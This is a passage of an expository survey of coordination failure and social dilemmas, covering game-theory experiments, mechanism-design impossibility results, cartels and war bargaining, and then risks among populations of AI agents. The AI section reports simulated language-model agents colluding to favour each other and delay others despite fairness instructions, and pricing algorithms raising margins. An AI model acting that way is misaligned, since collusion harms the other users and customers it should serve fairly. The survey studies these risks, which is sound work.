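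Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, notes that players began with widely different efforts, but these soon fell. By the tenth round, 72 percent chose an effort of 1, the most common choice in every group.

Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing. 84 percent of players chose 7 in the first round and 96 percent did by the fifth, which suggests that they understood the game. Although players had just seen one another choose high efforts, effort fell even faster than before when the cost returned, and 84 percent chose 1 within five rounds.

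Pairs did much better. When the same two people stayed together, 90 percent reached effort 7 within seven rounds, with the same payoff table. The belief threshold helps to explain this. If a player must choose between 7 and 1, and expects each of the others to choose one of those two, 7 is worth choosing if he is at least 50 percent sure that all the others will choose it. That requires being 50 percent sure of one person in a pair, but about 95 percent sure of each of the fourteen others in a group of fifteen.

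Group size is only part of the explanation, though. When players met a different partner each round, their efforts showed no clear trend, even though each group still had only two members. In a fixed pair, a player can choose 7 a few times at a small loss to encourage the other to follow. That makes little sense with a partner the player won't meet again.

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a game in which the payoff depended on the median effort of nine players rather than the minimum, so one low choice did little harm. Crawford reports that these groups settled at or near their first-round median. Again, the same payoffs allowed several outcomes, but here the first round determined which one a group reached.

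### How groups climb out

Other researchers have reproduced the collapse with groups of 6 to 14, but they have also found many ways to prevent or reverse it. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) surveys these methods. Some change the payoffs, for example by lowering the cost of effort or raising the reward for a high minimum. Those cases do little to distinguish the two views, since better payoffs should help under either.

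Other methods don't change the game's payoffs. Roberto Weber let groups grow slowly and made sure new members knew how the group had played so far. Groups that had built trust while small could then keep their efforts high as they grew. Andreas Blume and Ortmann let players announce the effort they intended to choose. Although these announcements were not binding and did not affect payoffs, groups reached the best equilibrium more often and faster.

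A third method was to auction places in the game, which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) did with the median game. In the version they had used earlier, each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $1.20 if all chose 6. Anyone who pays more than $1.20 for a place in such a game must expect the others to choose 7, and everyone else can work that out from the price. According to Devetag and Ortmann, the auction eliminated coordination failure.

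They conclude that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it, partly because conditions that help people coordinate, such as talking and seeing what others do, are common in ordinary life. But they admit that researchers in this field have made little effort to match their games to real situations. Their survey shows that many groups can recover, but it provides much less evidence about how often groups outside the laboratory need to.

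### The electronic mail game

Sending more messages does not always create the trust a group lacks. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), Ariel Rubinstein constructed a case in which no number of confirmations is enough. The version here has two hunters, Ann and Ben, and the same payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. On 40 percent of days there is a stag in the forest, and only Ann can see whether there is one. When there is, her computer automatically sends a message to Ben's, his computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. Each hunter sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

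1. If Ben receives nothing, there is almost certainly no stag, because that happens on 60 percent of days, whereas a stag together with a lost first message happens on only 0.4 percent. He hunts hares.
2. Suppose Ann has seen a stag and her computer has sent one message but received no reply. Either her message went astray or Ben's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because the confirmation can be lost only if her message arrived. So she thinks it slightly more likely than not that Ben received nothing and is hunting hares. She needs to be 75 percent sure of him, so she hunts hares too.
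3. Suppose Ben's computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing back. It is slightly more likely that his confirmation went astray than that Ann's next message did. In the first case Ann is in the position described in step 2 and hunts hares. Ben therefore does the same.
4. The same reasoning applies to Ann after two messages, to Ben after two, and so on without end.

Both hunters choose hares no matter how many messages they exchange. When there is a stag, there is about a 90 percent chance that the first ten messages all arrive. By then both know that there is a stag, both know that the other knows, and so on for several more levels. But the stag's presence never becomes common knowledge, and in this game they won't hunt the stag without that. If both had seen the stag together, hunting it would have been an equilibrium.

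The confirmations prevent Ann and Ben from coordinating. If Ann's computer sent only her first message and Ben's never replied, she would be 99 percent sure that he had received it, and they could both hunt the stag whenever it arrived. The argument also requires that each hunter be at least 50 percent sure the other will hunt the stag before joining in. If a hare were worth only 1, 25 percent would be enough, and the reasoning would already fail at step 2.

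Rubinstein himself doubted that someone whose screen showed seventeen messages would still play safe, and people rarely follow such a chain of reasoning very far. Still, the example shows that two people can agree completely about the facts, want the same outcome and be unable to rely on each other.

### How small private doubts select an equilibrium

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme obtained a related result without any messages. Suppose a hare is worth *x*, which varies from day to day, while half a stag is still worth 4 and a failed stag hunt 0. If both hunters know *x* exactly and it lies between 0 and 4, both equilibria are possible. Suppose instead that each hunter estimates *x* privately, with a tiny error, and that *x* is occasionally above 4 or below 0.

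A hunter who estimates *x* at slightly below 4 thinks it about as likely as not that the other's estimate is higher than his own. If the other's estimate is above 4, the other will certainly hunt hares. The chance that the other goes for the stag is therefore at most about one half, which makes the stag worth at most about 2, so he takes the hare. Knowing this, a hunter with a slightly lower estimate also takes the hare, and repeating the argument extends this choice to every estimate above 2. The same reasoning, starting from estimates below 0, leads hunters to choose the stag at every estimate below 2. The only outcome left is that they hunt the stag if a hare is worth less than 2 and hares if it is worth more. If a hare is worth 3, they miss out on the stag, although each knows almost exactly what everything is worth.

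When ten hunters must all take part, they switch to hares much earlier. A hunter at the switching point thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the other nine all have lower estimates of the hare's value than he does. Hunting the stag then has an expected value of 0.4 to him, so the group gives up on it once a hare is worth more than that.

People do not switch so sharply. In the experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, the share choosing the stag rose gradually as the belief needed fell, and some groups coordinated on the stag even when the belief needed was well above one half. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* found that uncertainty about the number of players affected choices more than private doubts about the payoffs did, and that behaviour was closer to the theoretical prediction when the number of players was uncertain. Private doubt about payoffs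 is therefore a possible cause of coordination failure, but probably not the main one.

### Whether a promise is enough

If expectations are the main problem, credible assurance should be enough to produce cooperation, without fines, quotas or any other change in the payoffs. Stag hunt experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) fit this prediction. A player earned 1,000 points for hunting stag with the other player, 800 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag alone. Most players chose hare when they couldn't send messages, but according to Devetag and Ortmann, coordination failure disappeared when both players could send a message before choosing.

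Robert Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, objected that such messages need not be believed. Suppose each hunter gets 10 if they hunt the stag together and 0 if he hunts it alone. A hare is worth 9 to him if the other hunter goes for the stag, but only 7 if both hunt hares. A hunter who has already decided on a hare wants the other to go for the stag, so he will promise to join the stag hunt. A hunter who really intends to hunt the stag will make the same promise. The promise is therefore no evidence of what either hunter will do, even though both would be best off if they kept it.

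In Cooper's game, a hare is worth 800 whatever the other player does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the other player. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) compared games of this kind with games in which a hare hunter does gain by misleading the other player, both with and without messages. Devetag and Ortmann count their results as support for Aumann.

Aumann's objection applies directly to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A constant defector earns 8 against someone who cooperates until betrayed but only 4 against another defector, so he gains if the other player believes his promise to cooperate. In the minimum-effort game, someone who chooses 1 gets $0.70 whatever the others do, so he has no motive to lie. Talk is thus least credible in the games that began as free-rider problems, where people may need stronger evidence, such as a record of past cooperation.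 In anti-coordination games such as chicken, even a credible promise can backfire, because a driver who is sure that the other will swerve does best to drive straight.

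## The view that private information is the cause

The third explanation of social dilemmas starts from the fact that people can lie about what they want or what they have done, just as a hunter can lie about whether he will join the stag hunt. Its defenders point out that groups can often bargain. Hardin's herdsmen could pay one another to keep fewer animals, and Olson's producers could sign a contract to share the cost of their lobby. The "Coase theorem", named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that such bargaining will always reach the efficient outcome, the one with the largest total gain. But if only the members know what a deal is worth to them, each may have a reason to misstate it, and a deal that would benefit everyone can fail.

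### A facility that two agents cannot finance

Suppose two agents are deciding whether to build a facility that both would use. Each values it at 4 or 9 with equal probability, independently of the other, and knows only its own value. The facility costs 12. Building is efficient if at least one agent values it at 9, because the total value is then at least 13, but not if both value it at 4, because the total is then only 8. A planner who knew both values would build unless both were 4.

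The agents can sign a binding contract that fixes, for each pair of reported values, whether they build and what each pays. For the contract to match the planner's choice, it has to meet three conditions:

1. **Participation.** Each agent must be willing to sign when it already knows its own value. An agent with a value of 4 gets the facility only if the other's value is 9, which happens half the time. Its expected benefit is 2, so it will pay at most 2 on average.
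2. **Honesty.** An agent with a value of 9 is sure to get the facility if it reports honestly. If it reports 4 instead, it gets the facility only half the time and loses 4.5 in expected benefit, but it pays only 2. The most it will pay for reporting honestly is therefore 2 + 4.5 = 6.5.
3. **Budget.** The payments must cover the cost. Each agent is equally likely to have either value, so it pays at most 4.25 on average, and the two together pay at most 8.5. They build three times out of four, at an expected cost of 0.75 × 12 = 9.

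The contract is 0.5 short, and no other contract can close the gap, because 2 and 6.5 are the most that the agents will pay. Suppose the agents instead split the cost equally if both report 9, and otherwise the agent that reports 9 pays 8 and the other pays 4. If an agent with a value of 9 reports it honestly, it gains 3 half the time and 1 half the time, or 2 on average. If it reports 4, it gains 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 2.5 on average, so it does better by lying.

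If the facility costs 10, the agents should build in the same cases as before, but the expected cost is only 7.5, below 8.5. They can pay 5 each if both report 9. If only one reports 9, that agent can pay 6 and the other 4. An agent with a value of 9 now gains an average of 3.5 by reporting honestly and still gains 2.5 by lying. Private information therefore prevents the efficient outcome only when the gains from building are small enough.

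Even at a cost of 12, the agents lose little in this example. Under the best contract they can sign, they build for certain if both report 9 and with 75 percent probability if only one does. Their expected total gain is 1.875, compared with 2 for the planner.

The agents could also match the planner if participation were compulsory. When only one reports 9, that agent would pay 7.5 and the other 4.5. Neither would gain by lying and the budget would balance, but an agent with a value of 4 would lose 0.25 on average. Both would sign this contract voluntarily before learning their own values, because each would expect to gain 1. Part of the problem is therefore that they bargain after learning their values.

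### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a general result of this kind for a seller with one object and one possible buyer. They assumed each knows only their own value for it, the two values are independent, and each value can lie anywhere within a range. The ranges overlap, so trade may or may not be worthwhile. Both care only about their expected gain, either can walk away, and no outsider adds money. Under these assumptions, no way of bargaining leads them to trade in exactly the cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

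The proof covers every set of bargaining rules because of a result called the revelation principle. A broker could replace any set of rules by asking both sides for their values and then bargaining for them as they would have done themselves in equilibrium. If a trader could gain by lying to the broker, he could also have gained by bargaining differently under the original rules, but in equilibrium no trader can gain that way. The proof therefore only needs to consider brokers to whom both sides tell the truth.

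In one example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average to make efficient trade possible, which equals the entire expected gain from trade. Without this subsidy, the traders do best by trading only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. They can achieve this by naming prices simultaneously and trading at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although they could have gained 0.2 between them. Trade happens 28 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, but the missed trades are the least valuable, so the traders still obtain 84 percent of the possible gain.

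The result depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a case in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, the two trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that an object's value in money does not depend on its owner's wealth, and find that efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

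### Why the problem grows with the group

The losses are modest with two members but can become almost total in a large group. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a yes-or-no decision that requires every member's agreement. Each member privately knows what a yes would be worth to him, which may be negative, and the values are independent. They proved that, under mild further conditions, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes approaches zero as the group grows. In one example, this happens even though it is common knowledge that a yes would be efficient.

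The facility illustrates the result if its cost rises with the number of members, at 6 per member:

| Members | Cost | Chance that building is worthwhile | Chance of building under the best voluntary contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 12 | 72 | 81% | 21% |
| 100 | 600 | 97% | less than 0.01% |

*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains why a large group can fail to fund a shared good when its members' values are private. A member who understates his value pays less but makes it more likely that the group will fail to raise the money. In a large group, a single report hardly affects that risk, but reporting honestly still raises his payment by as much as it would in a small one. In a group of a hundred, members who value the good at 9 will therefore pay barely more than those who value it at 4, so the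 group will raise only about 4 per member when it needs 6.

This resembles Olson's argument about large groups, except that here the members can sign contracts. They free ride by misreporting how much they value the good rather than by failing to pay. In the facility example, publishing everyone's true valuation would solve the problem, whereas Olson's result holds even if everyone agrees on the common good.

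The theorem depends, however, on the cost growing with the number of users. If the facility costs 12 however many people use it, three members can pay 4 each, and even those with the lower value will agree. According to *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021), Martin Hellwig showed in 2003 that when the cost stays fixed, the best achievable chance of providing the good approaches one as the group grows. The theorem therefore applies better to a service that costs more with each extra user than to something like a lighthouse. It also depends on members' values being independent. If the values are related, the others' reports give some indication of whether a member is telling the truth.

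Neeman also proposes a remedy, which he illustrates with a town that has a polluting factory. If the factory has the right to pollute, residents must pay it to cut back, so they understate how much the pollution bothers them. If each resident has a right to clean air, the factory must compensate all of them, so they overstate it. He suggests letting the factory produce up to a certain level and giving residents a veto beyond that. The incentives to understate and overstate can then offset each other, and if the level is well chosen, voluntary bargaining is sometimes efficient. Where it isn't, he finds that a small amount of coercion is enough.

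### Punishing bad luck

Members may also be unable to see what others have done, which weakens threats of retaliation like the one in the two-country fishery.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Maintaining the cartel is a social dilemma for its members, although customers are better off if it fails. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price can result from a firm secretly producing more or from weak demand.

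A simplified version uses the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are now average profits per quarter. Two firms play it indefinitely and value next quarter's profit at 0.9 times this quarter's. The chance of a low price in any quarter is 10 percent if both restrict output and 60 percent if one cheats. The firms agree to restrict output until the price is low, produce freely for a fixed number of quarters, and then start again.

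A firm that cheats gains 2 immediately but makes a price war 50 percentage points more likely, so a war must cost each firm at least 4 in today's terms to deter cheating. Allowing for the chance that a war would have broken out anyway, one lasting three quarters costs about 3.9 and one lasting four costs about 4.7, so the firms need wars of four quarters.

With that threat in place neither firm cheats, and both can infer this, so when the price falls each knows that weak demand was the cause. They must start a price war anyway, because if they did not punish low prices, cheating would be profitable. Cooperation lasts ten quarters on average and is followed by four quarters of war. The wars lower average profits from 3 to about 2.4. If cheating raised the chance of a low price only to 30 percent, even a permanent war would not deter it, and the agreement would collapse.

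According to Clarke (1983), George Stigler had already noted in 1964 that apparent cheating in a cartel may be only an unusual observation. Similarly, a herdsman who finds the pasture bare may not know whether to blame a neighbour or the weather. Such groups can go through periods of overuse even when every member is keeping to the agreement, and an outside observer might easily mistake those periods for free riding.

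### Why rational parties fight

War presents the same puzzle, because fighting is destructive and both sides could do better by agreeing at the outset to a settlement that reflects the war's likely result. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that only two mechanisms can explain why rational leaders fail to find such a settlement. One is private information about a state's strength or resolve, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is an inability to commit to a bargain that both sides prefer to war.

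As an example of the first, suppose states A and B dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. B has a 30 percent chance of winning if it is weak and a 70 percent chance if it is strong. Only B knows which it is, and A considers the two equally likely. War is therefore worth 15 to a weak B and 55 to a strong one. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights.

If A offers 55, B always accepts and A keeps 45. If A offers 15, a weak B accepts and A keeps 85, but a strong B fights and A ends up with 15 on average after war losses. The low offer gives A 50 on average, so A makes it, and war happens half the time. When it does, A would have done better by offering 55. A strong B cannot prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

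The second mechanism can cause war even if each side knows everything about the other. Suppose both states have an even chance of winning today, so war is worth 35 to each, but A will soon be strong enough to take all the land. A promises to leave B land worth 40 permanently. Both would prefer this to war, but nothing will hold A to its promise once it has grown stronger. B therefore fights now, unless A can give it something today that A cannot take back later. Inspecting A's army would not prevent the war, because it would only confirm that A will soon be stronger.

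Fearon considered both mechanisms plausible given historical cases. *War Is in the Error Term* objects that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the example, if A thought B at least 60 percent likely to be strong, it would make the higher offer and there would be no war, even though B's strength would still be secret. Powell (2006) stresses the limits of informational explanations and suggests that explanations based on commitment problems may help overcome them.

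### Verification and talk

If private information is the main cause of failure, verification should help where talk does not. An agent that values the facility at 9 can claim to value it at 4, so an unsupported claim is weak evidence. If the two agents could check each other's values, they would build the facility whenever it was worthwhile and could divide the cost according to those values. Audited sales figures would prevent the cartel's price wars, and a strong B could get a better offer from A by letting A inspect its army. AI agents might be able to verify more than people can if they can inspect each other's code.

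In the stag hunt, by contrast, hunters who want the same thing may need only to talk. The contrast isn't perfect, because at a cost of 10 the two agents with the facility report honestly without any checks, although they still need a contract that makes honesty in their interest.

A test of the prediction has to separate checking what people want from watching what they do. If members can see one another's choices, they can also punish free riders and gain confidence that others are contributing. More cooperation could then come from better information, the threat of punishment or greater confidence. A better test would verify members' private values while keeping their actions hidden or their contract unchanged. Members may also withhold useful knowledge because it would help a rival. Sometimes nobody has anything to reveal, as when a whole group is unsure how much it must contribute to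 avert a disaster.

### When everyone knows everything

Defenders of the incentive view object that the temptation to free ride remains even with full disclosure, as in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game and the common pool with eight users.

The usual reply is that these players can't sign binding contracts. If they could, the four players in the public goods game would agree to contribute everything. On this view, private information explains why groups that can make binding agreements still fail to make good ones. This is narrower than the claim that private information is the main cause of group failure, because many groups can't make binding agreements at all.

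Contracts don't remove free riding entirely either, since nobody has to sign. Three of the four players would gain by contracting without the fourth, because each would end with 24 tokens instead of 20. The fourth would get 44, more than the 32 each player gets if all four sign, so each would rather stay out while the others sign. Requiring all four to sign would solve this only if the other three would really abandon the deal when one player refused. In 2000, Avinash Dixit and Olson studied this incentive to stay out.

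In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) show how private information and free riding can combine. In their example, a community of ten needs three people to help organise an event. The event is worth 0.5 to each member, and each privately knows their own cost of helping, which lies between 0 and 1. Choosing three people at random seems acceptable to everyone beforehand, because even someone with the highest cost has an expected cost of only 0.3, less than the event is worth to them. But anyone whose cost is above 0.5 will refuse once chosen. It would be better to ask for volunteers, cancel the event if fewer than three come forward, and otherwise choose three of them at random.

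Without the power to compel people, even the best organisation eventually fails if the number of helpers needed rises too quickly as the group grows. The limit is roughly a hundredfold rise in helpers for a thousandfold rise in members. In very large groups, success becomes almost certain if the number needed grows more slowly than this, and almost impossible if it grows faster. Still, Battaglini and Palfrey find that organisation can help a great deal in groups of up to several thousand members.

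Similar distinctions appear in research on AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists commitment and trust separately from information asymmetries, which can cause failure even among agents with the same goal. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) names incentives for honesty and a balanced budget as common requirements in designing payments for language-model agents. But the impossibility theorems assume that members will misreport whenever they benefit from it. They would not apply to an agent that reports its user's wishes truthfully even when this disadvantages the user, although that user might then pay more than the others.

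## Opposing views on populations of AI agents

An agent that reports truthfully at its user's expense may be good for the group, but its user has a reason to replace it. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem will be. Some expect AI agents to face the same dilemmas as people even if each agent is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its user or developer wants. Others think agents can avoid these dilemmas because they can bargain and make commitments in ways people cannot. A third view is that copies of one model fail in a different way, because they respond alike to the same input.

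### Well-behaved agents in a bad situation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user perfectly, but if everybody has such an assistant, the restaurants will appear fully booked and end up half empty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that share prepaid credit for an online service and use it up well before it resets, stalling every agent's task, even if that agent used little. Making each agent more faithful to its own user would not help in either case.

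In a 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues call such shared tools and budgets "artificial commons". They want researchers to evaluate a model together with the rules it works under, and to vary the resource, the mix of agents, the enforcement and the ways of repairing cooperation after a breach. They concentrate on sanctions but do not simply want more punishment. They say a sanction should be proportionate and reversible, and agents should be able to tell what it was for. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly argues that training a model on human ratings may not be enough once it acts as an agent, and that designers must also attend to roles, incentives, observability and accountability.

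Much depends on what "aligned" means. An agent that cares only about its user is in the position of Hardin's herdsman, whereas an agent that also cares about other diners would not book every table. The agents that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied had a private goal of keeping their own electricity running and no instruction to preserve the shared reserve, so their failure doesn't show how agents with wider concerns would behave. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In one simulation, agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time and can pay a fee to secure a place. Two agents sometimes favoured each other and delayed the rest. In this and similar simulations, warnings and instructions to behave fairly often failed to prevent such behaviour when nothing in the environment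 enforced them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the failures by what the agents want and whether anyone else wants them to cooperate:

| Failure | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together | Two cars swerve to the same side |
| Conflict | Agents have partly different goals and miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Fleets empty a sea |
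| Collusion | Agents cooperate where others want them to compete | Sellers keep prices high |

"Conflict" is broader here than in ordinary speech because it includes the ruin of a commons. The stag hunt fits the scheme awkwardly. Both hunters prefer the stag, but their goals differ because one can safely take a hare while the other goes hungry. For colluders, collusion solves a social dilemma, so skills that help agents preserve a fishery could also help them overcharge customers. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors.

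According to the report, miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another, but conflict and collusion may get worse because more capable agents can pursue diverging goals more effectively. The report makes a similar point about private information. Better agents can exchange more information faster, but a used-car seller's agent still has a reason to hide faults, and a buyer's agent still has a reason to doubt what it is told.

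This view therefore predicts that changing the rules will help even with the same models, and that better models alone will often not resolve the conflict. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes comparing institutions systematically, which would test the first prediction.

### Packets, apples and learning by trial and error

Such dilemmas arose among computers long before language models existed. *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (RFC 970, 1985), by the engineer John Nagle, describes one in networks where machines forward data in small packets. If a machine forwards packets in order of arrival, a computer that sends more of them gets a larger share of the line, so each computer does best to send a lot, and the queue grows.

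Extra memory does not solve the problem, because packets have a limited lifetime. Suppose a machine forwards 100 packets a second and each packet expires after 15 seconds. Once more than 1,500 packets are waiting, every new one will expire before its turn comes, so the line stays busy but delivers nothing useful. Nagle proposed giving each sending computer its own queue and serving the queues in turn. A computer that floods the network then mainly lengthens its own queue, so it does better to hold back. Roy Turner applied Hardin's argument to AI in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems* (1993), warning that self-interested programs could ruin a resource they share.

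Programs that learn can reach the same outcome without anyone designing them to be selfish. Suppose two programs repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each learns which action has paid best, remembers nothing about earlier rounds when it chooses, and treats the other program as part of its surroundings. If both start by cooperating half the time, each earns an average of 2.25 per round. Defecting earns each program 3 on average and cooperating only 1.5, so both defect more often. A program that made this change alone would earn up to 3, but because both make it, each ends up with 1. They keep defecting even as their payoffs fall, because defecting still earns more whatever the other program does.

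In 2017, two groups of researchers at DeepMind studied this process in simulated worlds. Leibo and colleagues had two agents gather apples, and each could fire a beam that briefly removed the other. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but fired more when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks fired more often in this game but cooperated more in a second one, where wolves earned more by hunting together. Greater ability made agents better at whichever behaviour was rewarded and hard to learn.

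In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-pool Resource Appropriation*, Pérolat and colleagues put twelve agents in an orchard where apples grew back only near other apples. At first the agents harvested too poorly to do much damage. As they improved, they stripped the orchard. Later they learned to drive one another off with beams, and the apples recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any time.

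These experiments are weak evidence about today's language models, which learn largely from human text and usually do not learn from each encounter after release. But selection could cause the same drift if users keep whichever agent obtains the most for them.

### Bargaining at machine speed

The opposing view starts from transaction costs, the costs of finding the people affected by a decision, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. According to Coase, these costs keep people from settling such problems privately. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, argues that AI is making these costs collapse. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that software agents can conduct many negotiations at once and continue them for months, because the negotiations don't take up a person's time.

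Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes most fully what this might allow. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a family with an asthmatic child has an agent that charges diesel trucks for using the street. A truck's agent compares the charge with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting a factory's extra pollution. Krier thinks agents could remove one reason Olson's consumers and taxpayers never organised, which is that organising took more time and money than it was worth to each of them.

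Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows, however, that trade can fail even without transaction costs, because each side can gain by misstating how much it values the good. Krier recognises that a homeowner might demand an absurd price to let a developer build. He suggests that homeowners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software then make the developer a single offer with the same payment for every homeowner. He thinks homeowners would then gain nothing by exaggerating and would risk losing the deal.

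That isn't true if everyone must agree and the payment depends on what they enter. Suppose ten owners would each accept 10, and the developer would pay up to 200 in total. If they are all honest, each gets 10. If one enters 15, everyone must be paid 15, and the deal still goes through because the total is only 150. An outsider could remove this temptation to exaggerate by fixing the payment in advance, but then a single owner whose true minimum is higher could block a deal that would benefit the group as a whole. Krier also proposes taxing the price each owner claims, which makes exaggeration expensive but requires somebody with the power to collect the tax. He accepts that the state must still define rights and enforce contracts.

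Making tasks easier and less expensive can also create new dilemmas. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an agent can write a tailored letter with almost no effort or expense, each applicant gains by sending more of them, but employers then find it harder to pick out the right person. Websites similarly get large numbers of visits from agents, and the network company Cloudflare has responded by letting site owners charge for automated visits. Like Nagle's separate queues, the charge makes senders bear more of the burden they create.

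A second hope is that developers can train agents to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites experiments in which learning agents cooperated more when they disliked unequal outcomes or cared more about future rewards. Such training works best when one developer controls the whole population. If several companies build the agents, a cooperative agent may be easy to exploit.

### Programs that read each other

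The third hope is that agents can make commitments that others can check. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied players who submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea back to Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma has one rule, which is to cooperate if the other program is identical to this one and otherwise to defect. Call it Match. It has the following payoffs against two simpler programs:

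| | Match | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players submit Match, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else triggers defection and earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Submitting Match is also less risky than hunting a stag, because in this table it never does worse than always defecting.

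The rule is brittle, however, because a single extra space in one player's program stops the two from matching, and both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with logical proof. Its basic program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will find the proofs they need despite the apparent circularity, even if they are written differently.

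Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simpler method. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that action. When it meets a copy of itself, each simulation starts another, but the chain stops after about twenty steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies that choice. A program that always defects gets cooperation from Oesterheld's program only 5 percent of the time and earns 1.2 on average, well below the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

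### Disclosure with conditions

Programs could also help with private information. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2023) showed that new efficient equilibria can arise if agents reveal private information only when guaranteed that doing so won't leave them worse off.

The two agents deciding on a facility that costs 12 illustrate why the guarantee matters. Each values it at 4 or 9. Suppose one agent values it at 9 and proves this without asking for anything in return. If the other also values it at 9, it can keep quiet and pretend to value it at 4. The honest agent then pays 8 and gains 1, when an equal split would have given it a gain of 3.

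Now suppose each agent's program discloses only if the other's program also discloses and accepts the earlier split of the cost. Each agent pays 6 if both have a value of 9. If only one does, it pays 8 and the other pays 4. An agent with a value of 9 gains 2 on average, slightly more than the 1.875 it would get from the best contract without verification. An agent with a value of 4 gains nothing either way. Neither type loses by disclosing, and the facility gets built whenever it is worthwhile.

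### Whether the commitments would hold

The theory assumes that the program a player shows is the one that will act, and that the other player can work out what it will do. Both assumptions are harder to satisfy with language models. Companies seldom let competitors inspect their best models, and even someone who has all of a model's numerical settings cannot tell from them how it will act in a new situation. An agent's instructions are easier to inspect, but they show only what its user has told it. If Viktor exaggerates by telling his agent on the computing cluster that every run is urgent, even a perfect inspection of the agent will appear to confirm his claim. Independent evidence of urgency, such as a paper's submission deadline, would be more useful.

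Even with perfect verification, agents must still choose among many equilibria. Suppose the row player submits a program that cooperates half the time, the column player submits one that always cooperates, and each program defects against any other opponent. The row player then earns 4 on average and the column player 1.5. Neither gains by switching programs, since a player who does earns at most 1. Another pair of programs gives the larger share to the column player. If each player submits the program that favours itself, both programs defect and both players earn 1. The prisoner's dilemma thus becomes a bargaining problem, and commitments can make it worse because an agent can also commit itself to a threat.

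If this view is right, agents with reliable means of bargaining and verification should come close to the planner benchmark, even if they serve selfish users and no outsider imposes penalties. Results should also improve as agents become more capable. Researchers have begun to test contracts and mediators for language-model agents, but most of the work on programs that read each other's code is still theoretical.

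### When every agent is a copy

On the third view, the main problem is how similar the agents are, which neither earlier argument depends on. Suppose ten delivery robots share a charging station with five sockets, and all read the same forecast that electricity will be cheapest at two in the morning. If they are copies that always respond alike, all ten arrive at two. None of them wants this or has lied, and each would have come at three if it had known what the others would do.

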